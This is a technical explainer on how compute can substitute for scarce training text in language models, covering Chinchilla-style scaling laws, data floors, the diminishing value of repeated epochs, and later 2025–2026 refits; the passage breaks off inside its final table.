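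Meta's planning for Llama 3 shows that a large error in the amount of text can waste only a small share of the compute. To plan its largest model, Meta used the valley method, which fits a parabola to each valley. Real valleys are lopsided, and the sampled model sizes often aren't centred on the bottom, so the fitted minimum is in the wrong place. In *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2*, Czech, Xu and colleagues (2026) estimate that the token count Meta got from this method was about 60% above the true optimum. Training on that many tokens would waste 6.5% of a budget of 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or $1.4 million.

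The penalty is much higher for Gopher. By the refitted law, a compute-optimal run with 47 billion parameters and about 890 billion tokens would have reached the same loss. Gopher used a third of that text and twice the compute, which is close to the table's row for a third of the text. DeepMind had no shortage of text at the time and was following the older advice, but a developer who had only 300 billion tokens and refused to repeat any would have needed the same extra compute to reach that loss.

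From there the compute required rises quickly. A model trained on half of Chinchilla's text would need about 176 billion parameters, the size of GPT-3, to match the loss Chinchilla reached with 70 billion. With a quarter of the text, it would need 1.2 trillion parameters. With a sixth, it would need 38 trillion, more than 160 for every token, and training it would take about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, more than was used to train the largest Llama 3.1 model.

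### More text than the optimum

Many developers are at the other end of the table, training on far more tokens than the Chinchilla amount. According to *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (2024), OLMo-7B trained on 2.46 trillion tokens, 17.5 times the Chinchilla amount for its size, and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 reportedly trained on 15 trillion, over ten times the Chinchilla amount. Almost all 7-billion-parameter models of that period were similar.

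Training a smaller model on more text reduces the compute needed to run it. Hao and Merrill count 2 × N operations for each token a model with N parameters processes for users, regardless of how much text it was trained on. With twice the optimal text, a developer can reach the same loss with a model 43% smaller, but training takes 15% more compute. By this count, the smaller model saves compute overall once it has processed about as many tokens for users as the compute-optimal run would have used in training, which a widely used model can easily do.

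Llama 3 70B was trained at ten times the optimal ratio of tokens to parameters, which corresponds to the row with four times the text. According to the law, a compute-optimal model with the same loss would have had about 175 billion parameters and 3.7 trillion training tokens, and would have taken about 37% less compute to train. Llama 3 70B takes 60% less compute to run than that model would.

More text can shrink the model only so far, because at most it eliminates the data term, and the size term then accounts for all of the reducible loss. With these exponents, the model can't be smaller than about 15% of the optimal size and still reach the same loss.

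For a developer who overtrains, the exchange rate is negative. With only a quarter of the text for this model, Meta could have reached the same loss using less training compute, though the model would have needed 2.5 times as much compute to run. Developers who overtrain therefore use more text than they need to reach a given loss. This applies mainly to smaller models. Czech and colleagues note that developers still often train the largest models in their families close to the compute-optimal split.

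### Where the curve ends

The last row of the table is the data floor, where the size term is zero and the data term equals the whole reducible loss. That is (1 + β/α) times what the data term was at the optimum. Since the data term grows as D^(−β) when text is removed,

D_min/D_opt = (1 + β/α)^(−1/β).

For α = 0.35 and β = 0.37, the smallest fraction of the original data that can give the same loss is 2.057^(−2.70), or about 1/7. A developer would therefore need at least 200 billion new tokens to match Chinchilla. Villalobos and colleagues estimate in their toy model that data can be reduced at most tenfold, and the original DeepMind exponents give a limit of 8.5-fold.

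The floor is very sensitive to the exponents because 1/β is an exponent in the formula. When β is small, the data term changes slowly as a developer adds or removes text. The table below applies the formulas to six published fits, with unrounded exponents.

| Fit | α | β | Compute with half the text | Compute with a quarter | Data floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues, original | 0.339 | 0.285 | 1.21 | 3.2 | 1/8.5 |
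| Besiroglu and colleagues, 240 runs | 0.348 | 0.366 | 1.26 | 4.3 | 1/7.1 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues, all 245 runs | 0.345 | 0.452 | 1.30 | 6.0 | 1/6.4 |
| Olmo, transformer | 0.252 | 0.213 | 1.14 | 2.0 | 1/18 |
| Olmo, hybrid | 0.226 | 0.219 | 1.14 | 1.9 | 1/22 |
| Olmo, recurrent | 0.183 | 0.227 | 1.12 | 1.7 | 1/35 |

The Olmo rows come from *Olmo Hybrid* (Merrill, Li and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI, 2026), which compared three designs. The transformer, the standard design, compares each token directly with earlier ones. The recurrent network instead carries a fixed-size memory along the text, and the hybrid mixes the two. The researchers trained each design at seven sizes, from 60 million to 1 billion parameters, and measured the loss at five amounts of text.

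All six fits give fairly similar results for moderate shortages. Training on half the optimal text requires between 12% and 30% more compute. The results differ much more for severe shortages. The main fits put the floor anywhere from about 1/7 to about 1/36 of the optimal text (the 1/36 figure uses exponents rounded to two decimals), and including five unusual runs from the DeepMind data raises it to about 1/6. With a tenth of the optimal text, a developer would need about 8 times the compute according to the recurrent fit and 24 times according to the Olmo transformer fit. According to all of the DeepMind fits, no amount of compute would be enough.

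The exponents in the Olmo fits have wide, overlapping confidence intervals, and Merrill and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the designs, so the fits don't show that recurrent networks need much less text. When they set both exponents to 0.22 for all three designs, which implies a floor of about 1/23, the clear difference was in B, which was 12% lower for the hybrid than for the transformer. A lower B means that the hybrid needs less text for any given loss, but its floor is the same fraction of its own optimum. The gap between the Olmo and DeepMind exponents is harder to explain, because the two teams used different text, tokenizers and test sets, and nobody has isolated which of these matters.

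The fitted values are also uncertain because changes in E, the exponents and the coefficients can partly offset one another. A higher E means more of the loss is permanent, so the rest has to shrink faster to match the same runs. In the first three rows of the table, E rises from 1.69 to 1.82 to 1.89 as β rises from 0.285 to 0.452. The fit also depends heavily on how parameters are counted. When Schaeffer and colleagues raised or lowered every model's parameter count in the DeepMind data by up to 40 million, α ranged from 0.20 to 0.48. With β at 0.37, those values would put the floor at 1/17 and about 1/5. A change of 40 million would be negligible for a frontier model, but the smallest models in the data had only about 42 million parameters.

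### How far the experiments reach

Extrapolating the law to larger models is less of a problem than extrapolating it to scarcer text. Merrill and colleagues fitted the law to transformers of up to a billion parameters, then used it to predict the losses of the 7-billion and 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 models. They predicted 2.16 and 2.05, and the measured losses were 2.17 and 2.02. But both models were trained on more than 5 trillion tokens, over 170 per parameter, so this comparison tests the law only where text is plentiful.

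The other end has been tested much less. The Olmo runs used between 10 and 160 tokens per parameter. If loss is held constant, cutting the text by about 28% from the optimal amount already lowers the ratio to 10, so even the estimate of the extra compute needed to halve the text is an extrapolation from those runs.

The DeepMind data include five runs with fewer than 0.4 tokens per parameter, and the law doesn't fit them. Besiroglu and colleagues recovered these runs along with the 240 in their main fit, but excluded them because the formula couldn't fit their losses, which were up to 70% higher than those of other models with similar compute. They couldn't tell why the losses were so high. On the equal-loss curve with exponents of 0.35 and 0.37, the ratio falls below 0.4 tokens per parameter when a developer has less than about 27% of the optimal text. The table's figures for a quarter,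 a fifth and a sixth of the optimal text are therefore in a range where the only five runs all had higher losses than the law predicts. If those runs are representative, making up for a severe shortage takes more compute than the table gives, perhaps much more. But they aren't evidence either way if something went wrong in them, such as a badly chosen learning rate.

The floor depends on the form of the equation as well as its constants. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats a scaling law as a local empirical model, since experiments in different ranges can produce different slopes. Czech and colleagues list several rival forms, including the 2020 OpenAI law, which adds a size term and a data term and raises the sum to a power. That law also has a floor, for the same reason. The floor would disappear only if the data term kept shrinking as the model grew, with larger models learning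 more from each token without limit. None of the runs in these studies comes close enough to the supposed floor to rule that out.

*Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues, 2026) points out that the law also assumes every token is new, so it has no term for the overfitting of oversized models on repeated text. Nor does it include any gain from training on the same text again. For a developer with a quarter of the optimal text, a second pass over the data would be a much more obvious use of compute than a model eighteen times larger.

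## What a repeated token is worth

A developer who runs short of text can train on the same text again. A second epoch requires more compute but no new data or change to the training method, so repetition is the simplest way to replace data with compute.

How well repeating data replaces new data depends on how much a model gains from text it has already processed. Effective data, D′, is the amount of fresh text that would have given the same loss in one epoch. If two epochs over 100 billion tokens give the same loss as one epoch over 197 billion fresh tokens, then D′ is 197 billion, and the 100 billion repeated tokens were worth 97% as much as new ones.

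Until 2023 there was little evidence on how much repeated tokens help in training large language models. Most developers trained for a single epoch, and some researchers advised against repeating text at all. Meta had trained Galactica for about four epochs, and its loss kept falling, but nobody had trained a matching model on fresh text, so the value of the extra epochs was unknown.

### The experiments

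Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues made that comparison in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023). They trained more than 400 models, with roughly 10 million to 9 billion parameters, on up to 900 billion processed tokens and for up to 1,500 epochs. Most of the text came from C4, a filtered collection of web pages.

In one set of experiments, "Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models" fixed the unique text at 100 million, 400 million or 1.5 billion tokens and varied the model size and the number of epochs to find how best to use extra compute when text is limited. In another set, it fixed the compute for each model size. A model with 2.8 billion parameters processed 55 billion tokens, one with 4.2 billion processed 84 billion, and one with 8.7 billion processed 178 billion. At each size, one run used only fresh text, and seven others used between a half and about a 44th as much unique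 text, repeated until the total was the same. Because size and compute were equal within each group, any difference in loss came from the repetition. Finally, the paper fitted a formula to the runs.

To make the comparisons fair, they drew each smaller dataset from the larger one and reshuffled the data after every epoch. They also matched the learning-rate schedule to the length of each run, which the OpenAI team had not done in 2020. They measured loss on held-out text because the models trained with the most repetition had the lowest loss on the training text.

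### Deriving the formula

Suppose each pass over a text is worth a fixed fraction, 1 − δ, of the pass before. If R is the number of repeats, which is the number of epochs minus one, the effective data is

D′ = U + (1 − δ)U + (1 − δ)²U + … + (1 − δ)^R × U.

This is a geometric series, and its sum is

D′ = U + U × [(1 − δ)/δ] × [1 − (1 − δ)^R].

Muennighoff and colleagues call the fraction (1 − δ)/δ R*. When δ is small, (1 − δ)^R is close to e^(−R/R*), so

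D′ = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*)).

When R is much smaller than R*, the formula reduces to D′ ≈ U × (1 + R), which equals D, so repeated text is worth about as much as new text. When R is much larger than R*, the exponential term approaches zero and D′ levels off at U × (1 + R*). Repeating the corpus can therefore add at most R* times its size in effective data.

The fit gave an R* of 15.4, or a δ of about 0.06, so each pass is worth about 6% less than the one before. (The paper describes 1 − 1/R* as the fraction of its value that a token loses with each repetition, but in the formula it is roughly the fraction the token keeps.)

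| Epochs | Effective data, as a multiple of the corpus | Average value of a repeated token | Value of a token in the last pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.97 | 97% | 97% |
| 4 | 3.7 | 91% | 85% |
| 8 | 6.6 | 80% | 66% |
| 16 | 10.6 | 64% | 39% |
| 32 | 14.3 | 43% | 14% |
| 64 | 16.1 | 24% | 2% |
| unlimited | 16.4 | 0% | 0% |

Training for 64 epochs instead of 16 takes four times the compute at a fixed model size but yields only about 50% more effective data. Muennighoff and colleagues call R* roughly a half-life, but under the formula, the value of an additional pass falls by half after about 11 repeats.

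*Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026) gives the rule as researchers usually cite it: up to four epochs do almost no harm, gains remain meaningful until about 16, and they end at 40. By the formula, however, the 40th pass is still worth 8% of a pass over fresh data. Few developers would spend the compute for so small a gain.

### The discount for oversized models

Enlarging a model from 1 billion to 10 billion parameters can't help if the training text is a single token, because one token leaves nothing more for the extra parameters to fit. Yet the Chinchilla law predicts the same drop in loss as it does for a billion tokens. Muennighoff and colleagues therefore discount excess parameters in the same way as repeated text.

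Let N_U be the compute-optimal model size for U unique tokens, about one parameter for every 20 tokens. A model larger than that has an effective size of

N′ = N_U + N_U × R*_N × (1 − e^(−(N/N_U − 1)/R*_N)),

where R*_N is 5.3. However large the model is, it counts for at most 6.3 times N_U. The complete law is

L = 1.87 + 521/N′^0.353 + 1,488/D′^0.353.

They took the constants from DeepMind's runs on C4 and fitted only the two ceilings, using 182 of their own runs. They left out most runs in which too many epochs or parameters made the loss rise, because under the formula, loss can level off but not rise.

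This discount greatly reduces how much data a larger model can replace on its own. In a single pass, a model of unlimited size would need a little under half the text of a compute-optimal run to reach the same loss. Without the discount, it would need about a seventh.

Excess parameters also lose value faster than repeated tokens, so under the law, it is better to add epochs than to enlarge the model. Muennighoff and colleagues tested this with 25 billion unique tokens and 9.3 × 10²¹ FLOP. A model with 6.3 billion parameters, trained for 9.7 epochs, reached a loss of 2.359, compared with 2.376 for a model with 8.7 billion parameters trained for 7.1 epochs. By the same law, Meta should have given Galactica 40 billion parameters and almost 13 epochs instead of 120 billion parameters and four. Meta had stopped training when the loss rose slightly at the start of the fifth epoch. Muennighoff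 and colleagues saw similar rises at the start of new epochs in their own runs, but the loss soon started falling again.

### Four epochs

The rule of thumb about four epochs comes from the fixed-compute runs. The 8.7-billion-parameter model trained for four epochs on 44 billion unique tokens had a loss only 0.5% higher than the same model trained for one epoch on 178 billion. The fitted law predicts a gap of about 0.7%.

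A gap of 0.5% in total loss is about 3% of the reducible loss, because most of the total is irreducible. A compute-optimal run on fresh text would need 15 to 20% more compute to lower its reducible loss by that much. For a developer who has only a quarter of the text, repeating it is still well worthwhile.

The models' scores on 19 language tasks also changed little through four epochs. On a scale where random guessing scores 0, the 2.8-billion-parameter models averaged 20.9 after one epoch, 20.6 after four, 19.2 after 14 and 14.1 after 44, all with the same total number of training tokens. On OSCAR, a noisier web collection, the average fell from 19.4 to 18.2 by the fourth epoch, a drop near the limit of what chance could explain with five models per setting.

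Muennighoff and colleagues also replaced up to half of the text with Python code without lowering the average score on these tasks. They suggest doubling a corpus with code and then training for four epochs. This gives eight times as many training tokens, which they expect to be about as good as unique ones. Only the repetition replaces data with compute, because the code is additional data and would presumably count toward a cap on all training data.

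### The exchange rate with repetition

The law can be used to estimate how much extra compute makes up for missing text when a developer can both repeat text and enlarge the model. The figures below aren't in the paper. They come from finding, for each amount of text, the combination of model size and epochs that reaches the target loss with the least compute. Text, model size and compute are relative to a compute-optimal run on fresh text with the same loss. The last column shows the earlier single-pass figures, which don't include a discount for oversized models.

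| Text | Epochs | Model size | Compute | Average exchange rate | Compute, single pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 2.3 | 0.9 | 1.07 | 0.09 | 1.26 |
| 1/3 | 3.8 | 0.9 | 1.2 | 0.16 | 2.1 |
| 1/4 | 5.7 | 1.0 | 1.4 | 0.23 | 4.4 |
| 1/5 | 8.3 | 1.0 | 1.6 | 0.31 | 13 |
| 1/6 | 11 | 1.1 | 2.0 | 0.39 | 91 |
| 1/8 | 22 | 1.3 | 3.7 | 0.63 | impossible |
| 1/9 | 35 | 1.6 | 6.5 | 0.85 | impossible |
| below about 1/10 | impossible | impossible | impossible | | impossible |

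Repeating text reduces the extra compute needed to make up for a moderate shortage. A developer with a quarter of the optimal text needs about 40% more compute if it repeats the text, but more than four times as much if it uses the text only once, even under the more favorable scaling law. The best response to a moderate shortage is to keep the model about the same size and process somewhat more tokens in total. A noticeably larger model is worthwhile only when the developer has less than about a sixth of the optimal text.

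Matching a training run takes at least about a tenth as much unique text, even though repetition can multiply effective data by up to 16. Matching a run on 16 times as much text would also require 16 times the effective model size, and adding parameters can multiply effective size by at most 6.3.

The fixed-compute runs best support the upper part of the table, because they include models trained for up to 14 epochs that the law fits well. At 44 epochs, the measured loss was much higher than the law predicted. The last two rows, at 22 and 35 epochs, fall between those points, so repetition may do more harm there than the table shows.

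### A hundred million tokens

The study's most extreme substitution of compute for data used 100 million unique tokens, about as much text as remains after filtering one web collection for Basque or Slovenian. The compute-optimal model for a single epoch has about 7 million parameters and reached a loss of 8.10. The best of the 93 models trained on this text had 146 million parameters and reached a loss of 3.72 after 59 epochs. For a model of that size, 59 epochs was still the best length when near-duplicate passages were first removed from the source text.

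Muennighoff and colleagues say the best result took around 7,000 times as much compute as the single-epoch run. But by their own figures, the model had 21 times the parameters and processed 59 times the tokens, which comes to only about 1,200 times the compute by the 6ND estimate.

The two runs ended at very different losses, so neither ratio is an exchange rate. To get one, the repeated run has to be compared with a run on fresh text that also reaches a loss of 3.72. According to the law, that would take about 1.2 billion tokens, a model with 63 million parameters and 4.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. The repeated run used 5.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, so it reached the same loss with a twelfth of the text and 11 times the compute. The average exchange rate is ln 11 ÷ ln 12, or about 1. With the published figure of 7,000, it would be about 1.7.

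This estimate relies on a law that is inaccurate for such small runs. It predicts a loss of 6.1 for the single epoch, far below the measured 8.10, possibly because the model had hardly begun to train. Each update used about half a million tokens, so one epoch over 100 million tokens took only about 190 updates. Comparing the measured runs makes repetition look even better. The single-epoch run on 1.5 billion tokens had a loss of 4.36, well above the 3.72 that the best model reached with a fifteenth of the text and seven times the compute. That implies an average rate below 0.7. But some of the advantage probably came from making enough updates, which would also have been possible on fresh text with smaller batches.

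### How firm the ceiling is

The best model on 100 million tokens also beat the law's predicted limit, which is a loss of 3.88 for that much text, even with unlimited compute. At least for this corpus, the fitted limit was too high.

Small changes to the formula also change the ceiling. Muennighoff and colleagues tried several versions on the same 182 runs. The table gives each version's R² (the share of the variation in loss it explains), along with the effective data and the data floor it implies.

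| Version | R² | Effective data, 4 epochs | 16 epochs | Ceiling | Data floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discount on repeated text only | 0.74 | 2.9 | 3.9 | 3.9 | 1/28 |
| Both discounts, exponential formula | 0.78 | 3.7 | 10.6 | 16 | 1/9.8 |
| Both discounts, exact geometric series | 0.81 | 3.9 | 14.8 | 96 | 1/9.5 |

With neither discount, R² is only 0.14, so the runs clearly show that repeated tokens, excess parameters or both lose value, but how much of the loss comes from each is less clear. The exact series fits slightly better than the exponential formula, but its ceiling is 96 times the corpus instead of 16. Muennighoff and colleagues chose the exponential formula because it has fewer terms and is easier to interpret. For repeated text, the two are almost the same when δ is small. They differ more for excess parameters, where δ is large, and under the exact series more of the lost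 value comes from oversized models and less from repetition.

The value of the first few repeats is therefore much more certain than the figure of 16. With both discounts, four epochs are worth 3.7 to 3.9 times the corpus whichever formula is used. Even the data floor stays close to a tenth, because a higher ceiling on text comes with a lower ceiling on model size. Discounting only text gives a much lower floor, but it lets a model of unlimited size learn without limit from a fixed text, which the second discount was meant to prevent.

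An R* of about 15 was the standard estimate until 2025. *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) still adopted the same formulas to compare how well two kinds of language model use repeated text. Muennighoff and colleagues had kept most training settings fixed and warned that the returns from repetition could depend on them. Later researchers found that the returns do change with stronger regularization, meaning stronger measures against overfitting. Others question whether R* is a constant. *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling* (2026) objects that under this law more repetition always helps, whereas in practice too many epochs raise the loss. Lovelace and colleagues find that the damage from repetition grows with model size. If they are right, a ceiling fitted mostly to small models would be too high for anyone whose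 model is large for its corpus. For a frontier developer with the same ratio of parameters to text as those small models, it would be too high only if size itself matters.

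## Whether repetition loses value as models grow

The 2023 repetition law uses the same R*, 15.4, for every model and corpus. If that value held at all scales, repetition could increase the effective size of a trillion-token corpus by the same factor as a hundred-million-token one. Three scaling laws published in 2026 contradict this in different ways, and a 2025 theorem about a much simpler kind of model contradicts one of those three laws.

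### Runs in which the loss rose

The 2023 fit left out most of the runs in which the loss rose. Muennighoff and colleagues chose a formula in which the loss can't rise because they expected suitable regularization to prevent the increase, if necessary by removing all the excess parameters. A developer could also stop training earlier. A curve that levels off may therefore be good enough for estimating the best loss a corpus can give.

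Omitting the worst runs matters more if overfitting begins before the loss visibly rises. Overfitting would then also reduce the value of earlier epochs, and a fit without those runs would make repetition look better than it is.

### A penalty for overfitting

Lovelace and colleagues count repeated tokens at full value and add a separate penalty:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β + P × R × N/U.

P is a fitted constant, and R is again the number of repeats. With no repeats, the penalty is zero and the formula reduces to the Chinchilla law. Doubling the number of repeats or the model's size, or halving the corpus, doubles the penalty. As repeats increase, the data term flattens but the penalty keeps growing, so the loss eventually rises.

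They trained models with 15 million to 1.1 billion parameters on 50 million to 6 billion unique tokens of filtered web text, for up to 16 epochs. Only the models with 25 to 500 million parameters were trained for more than one epoch. On the repeated runs, the 2023 formula explains 58% of the variation in loss even after refitting, while the penalty law explains 95% and a longer version of it explains 99%. The penalty in the longer version grows roughly as R^1.7 × N^1.3 / U^0.85, so each further epoch adds a larger penalty than the one before.

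They also trained the model that each law predicts is best. With 500 million unique tokens and 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, the Chinchilla law, which treats repeated tokens as new, predicts that 700 million parameters and ten epochs are best. That model reached a loss of 3.02. The 2023 law's model had 950 million parameters and reached 2.96 after seven epochs. The longer penalty law's model had 2.2 billion parameters and reached 2.88 after three epochs. This law's model also had the lowest loss in the other two comparisons of this kind. In a separate run, a model with 700 million parameters reached 2.92 after five epochs on the same text, so doubling the compute by training for ten epochs caused overfitting and raised the loss.

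The advice from 2023 was the opposite, to prefer more epochs over a larger model. Lovelace and colleagues trace that advice to the constants that the 2023 law took from DeepMind's runs. Those constants explain only 71% of the variation among the 29 single-epoch runs in the 2023 data, which were trained without repeated data, while constants fitted to these runs explain 99%. With the refitted constants, the discount for oversized models nearly disappears, and the 2023 formula also favors larger models.

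The reanalysis leaves the question open, because the comparison with the most text still supports the older advice. With 25 billion unique tokens, the 2023 study's 6.3-billion-parameter model beat its 8.7-billion-parameter one by 0.017. The longer penalty law, with its constants from small runs, predicted that the larger model would win by about 0.05.

### What stronger regularization changes

Weight decay, a form of regularization, pulls every parameter slightly towards zero at each update, which makes it harder for a model to memorise particular passages. When Lovelace and colleagues raised it from the usual 0.1 to 1.0, P fell by about 70%, from 0.0231 to 0.0071. At 3.0, P fell to 0.0008. The 2023 expectation that regularization would control the damage was therefore largely right.

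But strong weight decay raises the loss of a single-epoch run at every compute budget, so it helps only when a developer repeats the text enough. With 250 million unique tokens, the law predicts that strong and standard weight decay give equal loss at about 3.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, and the two settings did give similar results around that point. When compute more than tripled to 10¹⁹ FLOP, the loss of the best configuration fell only from 3.15 to 3.14 under standard weight decay, but from 3.13 to 3.01 under strong weight decay. Compute had therefore almost stopped replacing data under the standard setting, but not under the stronger one.

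The figures below are derived from the longer version of the law and aren't in the paper. They give the effective data from eight epochs over 200 million unique tokens, as a multiple of the corpus. The 2023 formula gives a multiple of 6.6 for every model size, before its separate discount for excess parameters.

| Parameters | Standard weight decay | Strong weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| 48 million | 7.5 | 7.8 |
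| 246 million | 4.9 | 6.6 |
| 489 million | 2.8 | 5.1 |
| 1.1 billion (extrapolated) | 0.7 | 2.5 |

The 0.7 means eight epochs would be worse than one. All four models are much larger than the 10 million parameters that would be compute-optimal for one pass over this text, so the conditions are unfavourable for repetition. At 20 unique tokens per parameter, the short version of the law gives a penalty of only 0.003 for four epochs.

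A frontier developer needs to know whether the penalty for repeating data depends on model size itself or only on the ratio of size to text. In the short version, it depends only on the ratio. In the longer version, under standard weight decay, a model ten times larger with ten times the text has about three times the penalty. Under strong weight decay, the fitted exponents imply a penalty about a tenth smaller, a difference within the uncertainty. So the sign that large models overfit more at a given ratio comes from runs with weak regularization. These runs also used the same learning rate for every model size, which may have suited some sizes better than others.

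The size of the penalty also varies between studies. P was within 5% of its original value on a more heavily filtered set of educational web pages, but only about an eighth of that value on the 2023 runs, where the damage grew roughly in proportion to the number of repeats instead of faster. Refitting the 2023 formula for repeated text with suitable single-epoch constants gives an R* of 7.8 for the new runs with standard weight decay, 14 for those with strong weight decay, and 24 for the 2023 runs. R* seems to depend on how a developer trains the model as much as on the text.

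### A ceiling that falls with scale

Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, keep the idea of effective data but let the ceiling vary. They apply the same law to all derived tokens, including paraphrases as well as repeats. Each derived token is worth a fraction η of a fresh one, so the effective data is

D′ = U + η × (D − U).

If η is 1, repeating text is as good as finding more, and if it is 0, repetition is useless. For R repeats,

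η = (R*/R) × (1 − e^(−R/R*)),

which makes D′ the same as in the 2023 formula. The new part is the equation for the ceiling:

R* = K × (U/N)^ρ × N^σ.

For repetition, the fitted values are K = e^10.93, or about 56,000, ρ = −0.42 and σ = −0.41. Because both exponents are negative, the ceiling R* falls as the number of unique tokens per parameter increases, and also as the model grows with that ratio fixed. For a model with 600 million parameters and 20 unique tokens per parameter, R* is 56,000 × 20^(−0.42) × (6 × 10⁸)^(−0.41), or about 4.

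The table extends the calculation to larger models at the same ratio. Its last column gives the smallest share of the listed corpus that, with unlimited repetition and no increase in model size, could match a single pass over the whole corpus.

| Parameters | Unique tokens | R* | Effective data, 4 epochs | Smallest sufficient corpus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 4.0 | 3.1 | 8% |
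| 7 billion | 140 billion | 1.5 | 2.3 | 29% |
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.6 | 1.6 | 58% |

If R* were constant at 15.4, every value in the last column would be 6%. If the fitted trend continued to 70 billion parameters, repetition could make up for a shortage of at most about two fifths of the text.

Only the first row falls within the range of the experiments. Qin and colleagues trained models with 14 million to 600 million parameters on 30 million to 30 billion unique tokens, using over 250,000 H100 hours. The last row extrapolates their fit to a model more than a hundred times larger than any they trained. They did tune the learning rate and weight decay, and found that more repetition required much stronger weight decay, up to 1.6 for small models. Weak regularization is therefore a less plausible explanation for the falling ceiling than for the penalty.

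A varying R* also fits their repeated runs better than a constant one. When they predicted each run from all the others, the typical error in loss was 2.0% with a varying R* and 2.8% with a constant. When they fitted the law to the 14- and 30-million-parameter models and used it to predict models of up to 600 million parameters, the typical error was about 8%. That is too large to confirm the ceiling, because training for four epochs instead of on fresh text often changes the loss by only 1 or 2%.

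The two exponents also lead to an odd result. Since ρ and σ are almost equal, model size nearly cancels out:

(U/N)^(−0.42) × N^(−0.41) = U^(−0.42) × N^0.01.

For a given corpus, the ceiling is thus practically the same for small and large models. It falls in the table only because the corpus grows with the model to keep the ratio at 20. Qin and colleagues compared versions in which R* depends only on model size or only on tokens per parameter, but not one in which it depends only on corpus size. The cancellation is also uncertain, as the 95% interval for ρ runs from −0.71 to −0.15.

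In this form, the law gives an R* of 15.4, the 2023 constant, for a corpus of about 450 million tokens. The 2023 experiments with a fixed corpus used 100 million, 400 million and 1.5 billion tokens. The two studies roughly agree about corpora of that size but disagree about whether the number applies to larger ones.

### Overfitting that doesn't depend on epochs

Bryant and Liu (2026), in *Practical Scaling Laws*, separate three causes of high loss: a model that is too small, training that is too short, and overfitting. In the notation used here,

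h = a/N^α + b/D^β + c × N^γ/U^δ,

L = E + (L₀ − E) × h/(1 + h).

L₀ is the loss of a model that has learned nothing and gives every token the same probability. For a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, it is ln 50,257, or 10.8. The second line keeps the loss between L₀ and the floor E, whereas the loss in the Chinchilla formula goes to infinity as the amount of training text approaches zero.

The third term depends on the size of the model and the amount of distinct text but not on the number of epochs. The term can omit epochs because Bryant and Liu define loss as the lowest value reached during training, so a developer who stops in time avoids any later rise. Under this law, training for longer never raises the loss, but enlarging the model beyond a certain size does, even with unlimited compute.

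Their fit to the 2023 runs gives a best size of about 130 million parameters for 100 million unique tokens, and a lowest possible loss of 3.66. The 2023 study's best model for that much text was close to this, with 146 million parameters and a loss of 3.72. Those runs are part of the fit, so the agreement isn't independent evidence. The three-term law also gives a loss of 3.84 for that model, higher than the measured 3.72.

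To test extrapolation, Bryant and Liu fitted several laws to nine sets of experiments, leaving out either the runs with the most compute or those with the most data. Their own law had the lowest error in 16 of 18 tests. In one of the two exceptions, which used small language models trained on simple stories for up to about 5,000 epochs, the 2023 law predicted the runs with the most compute more than twice as accurately as theirs. The effect of model size also differs greatly between datasets. Doubling model size raises the overfitting term by about 70% on the 2023 runs but by only 2% on the stories.

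The law can also include the cost of data. If each unique token has a price and each FLOP has a price, the best plan for a fixed budget is the one where an extra dollar lowers the loss equally whether the developer spends it on text, a larger model or longer training. Bryant and Liu work through an example with a budget worth about 10²² FLOP:

| Price of a token, in FLOP | Parameters | Unique tokens | Epochs | Loss |
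|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.2 billion | 320 billion | 1 | 2.14 |
| 10¹⁰ | 4.4 billion | 120 billion | 2.7 | 2.14 |
| 10¹² | 1.2 billion | 6.3 billion | 80 | 2.30 |
| 10¹³ | 210 million | 860 million | 1,250 | 2.66 |

As text becomes more expensive, the best plan uses less of it, more epochs and a smaller model. The first step cuts the text by 63% and leaves the loss unchanged to two decimals. But the overfitting constants are illustrative, and the 80 and 1,250 epochs depend on the assumption that repetition does no damage. The penalty law would rule out training for that many epochs. Some real prices are also well above the highest in the table. Microsoft paid 4 cents a token for books, which would buy about 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP at the rental price and chip speed used earlier.

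### A theorem about larger datasets

In *Larger Datasets Can Be Repeated More*, Yan, Wen and colleagues (2025) study repetition in linear regression, which predicts a number as a weighted sum of its inputs and is simple enough to allow proofs. They derive D′/U, the ratio of effective data to corpus size.

In their main case, every input varies enough to be learned at a reasonable speed, and the learning rate stays constant during training. If the number of epochs is far below ln U, the part of the loss that training can remove is about a × ln(D)/D. It depends only on the data processed, so a repeated example is worth as much as a new one. If the number of epochs is far above ln U, this part of the loss is about b/U, and further epochs don't help. To find the ceiling, set the loss from a single pass over D′ examples equal to the second expression:

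a × ln(D′)/D′ = b/U, so D′/U = (a/b) × ln D′.

The ceiling therefore grows with the logarithm of the dataset's size. A dataset with a million examples has about twice the ceiling of one with a thousand.

The logarithm comes from a weakness of single-pass training with a constant learning rate. The rate has to be high enough for the model to get near the right answer in one pass, but a high rate also leaves more noise in the final weights. Training for several epochs allows more steps at a lower rate. If the learning rate falls over the course of training, as it does for most language models, a single pass loses only a constant factor, and the ceiling stays below a limit that doesn't grow with the dataset.

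In a second case, some features are much rarer than others, as with words in a language, and take longer to learn. The ceiling then grows as a power of the dataset size. This may be because a larger dataset contains more rare features, which the model needs several passes to learn fully.

N in the theorem is the number of examples, and model size is fixed in the main case, although Qin and colleagues describe the theorem as showing that reuse improves with model size. The theorem therefore doesn't contradict the claim that larger models gain less from repetition, but it does conflict with the fitted exponents, by which a larger corpus has a lower ceiling at any given model size.

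The conflict extends to language models. Yan and colleagues also trained a language model with 331 million parameters on datasets of 200 million to 2 billion unique tokens, for 100 epochs each. They recorded the number of epochs at which the effective data fell to 75% of the tokens processed. The table compares the trend line through their results with values calculated from the other laws for a model of that size.

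| | 200 million unique tokens | 2 billion unique tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Trend line through the measurements | 4 epochs | 6 epochs |
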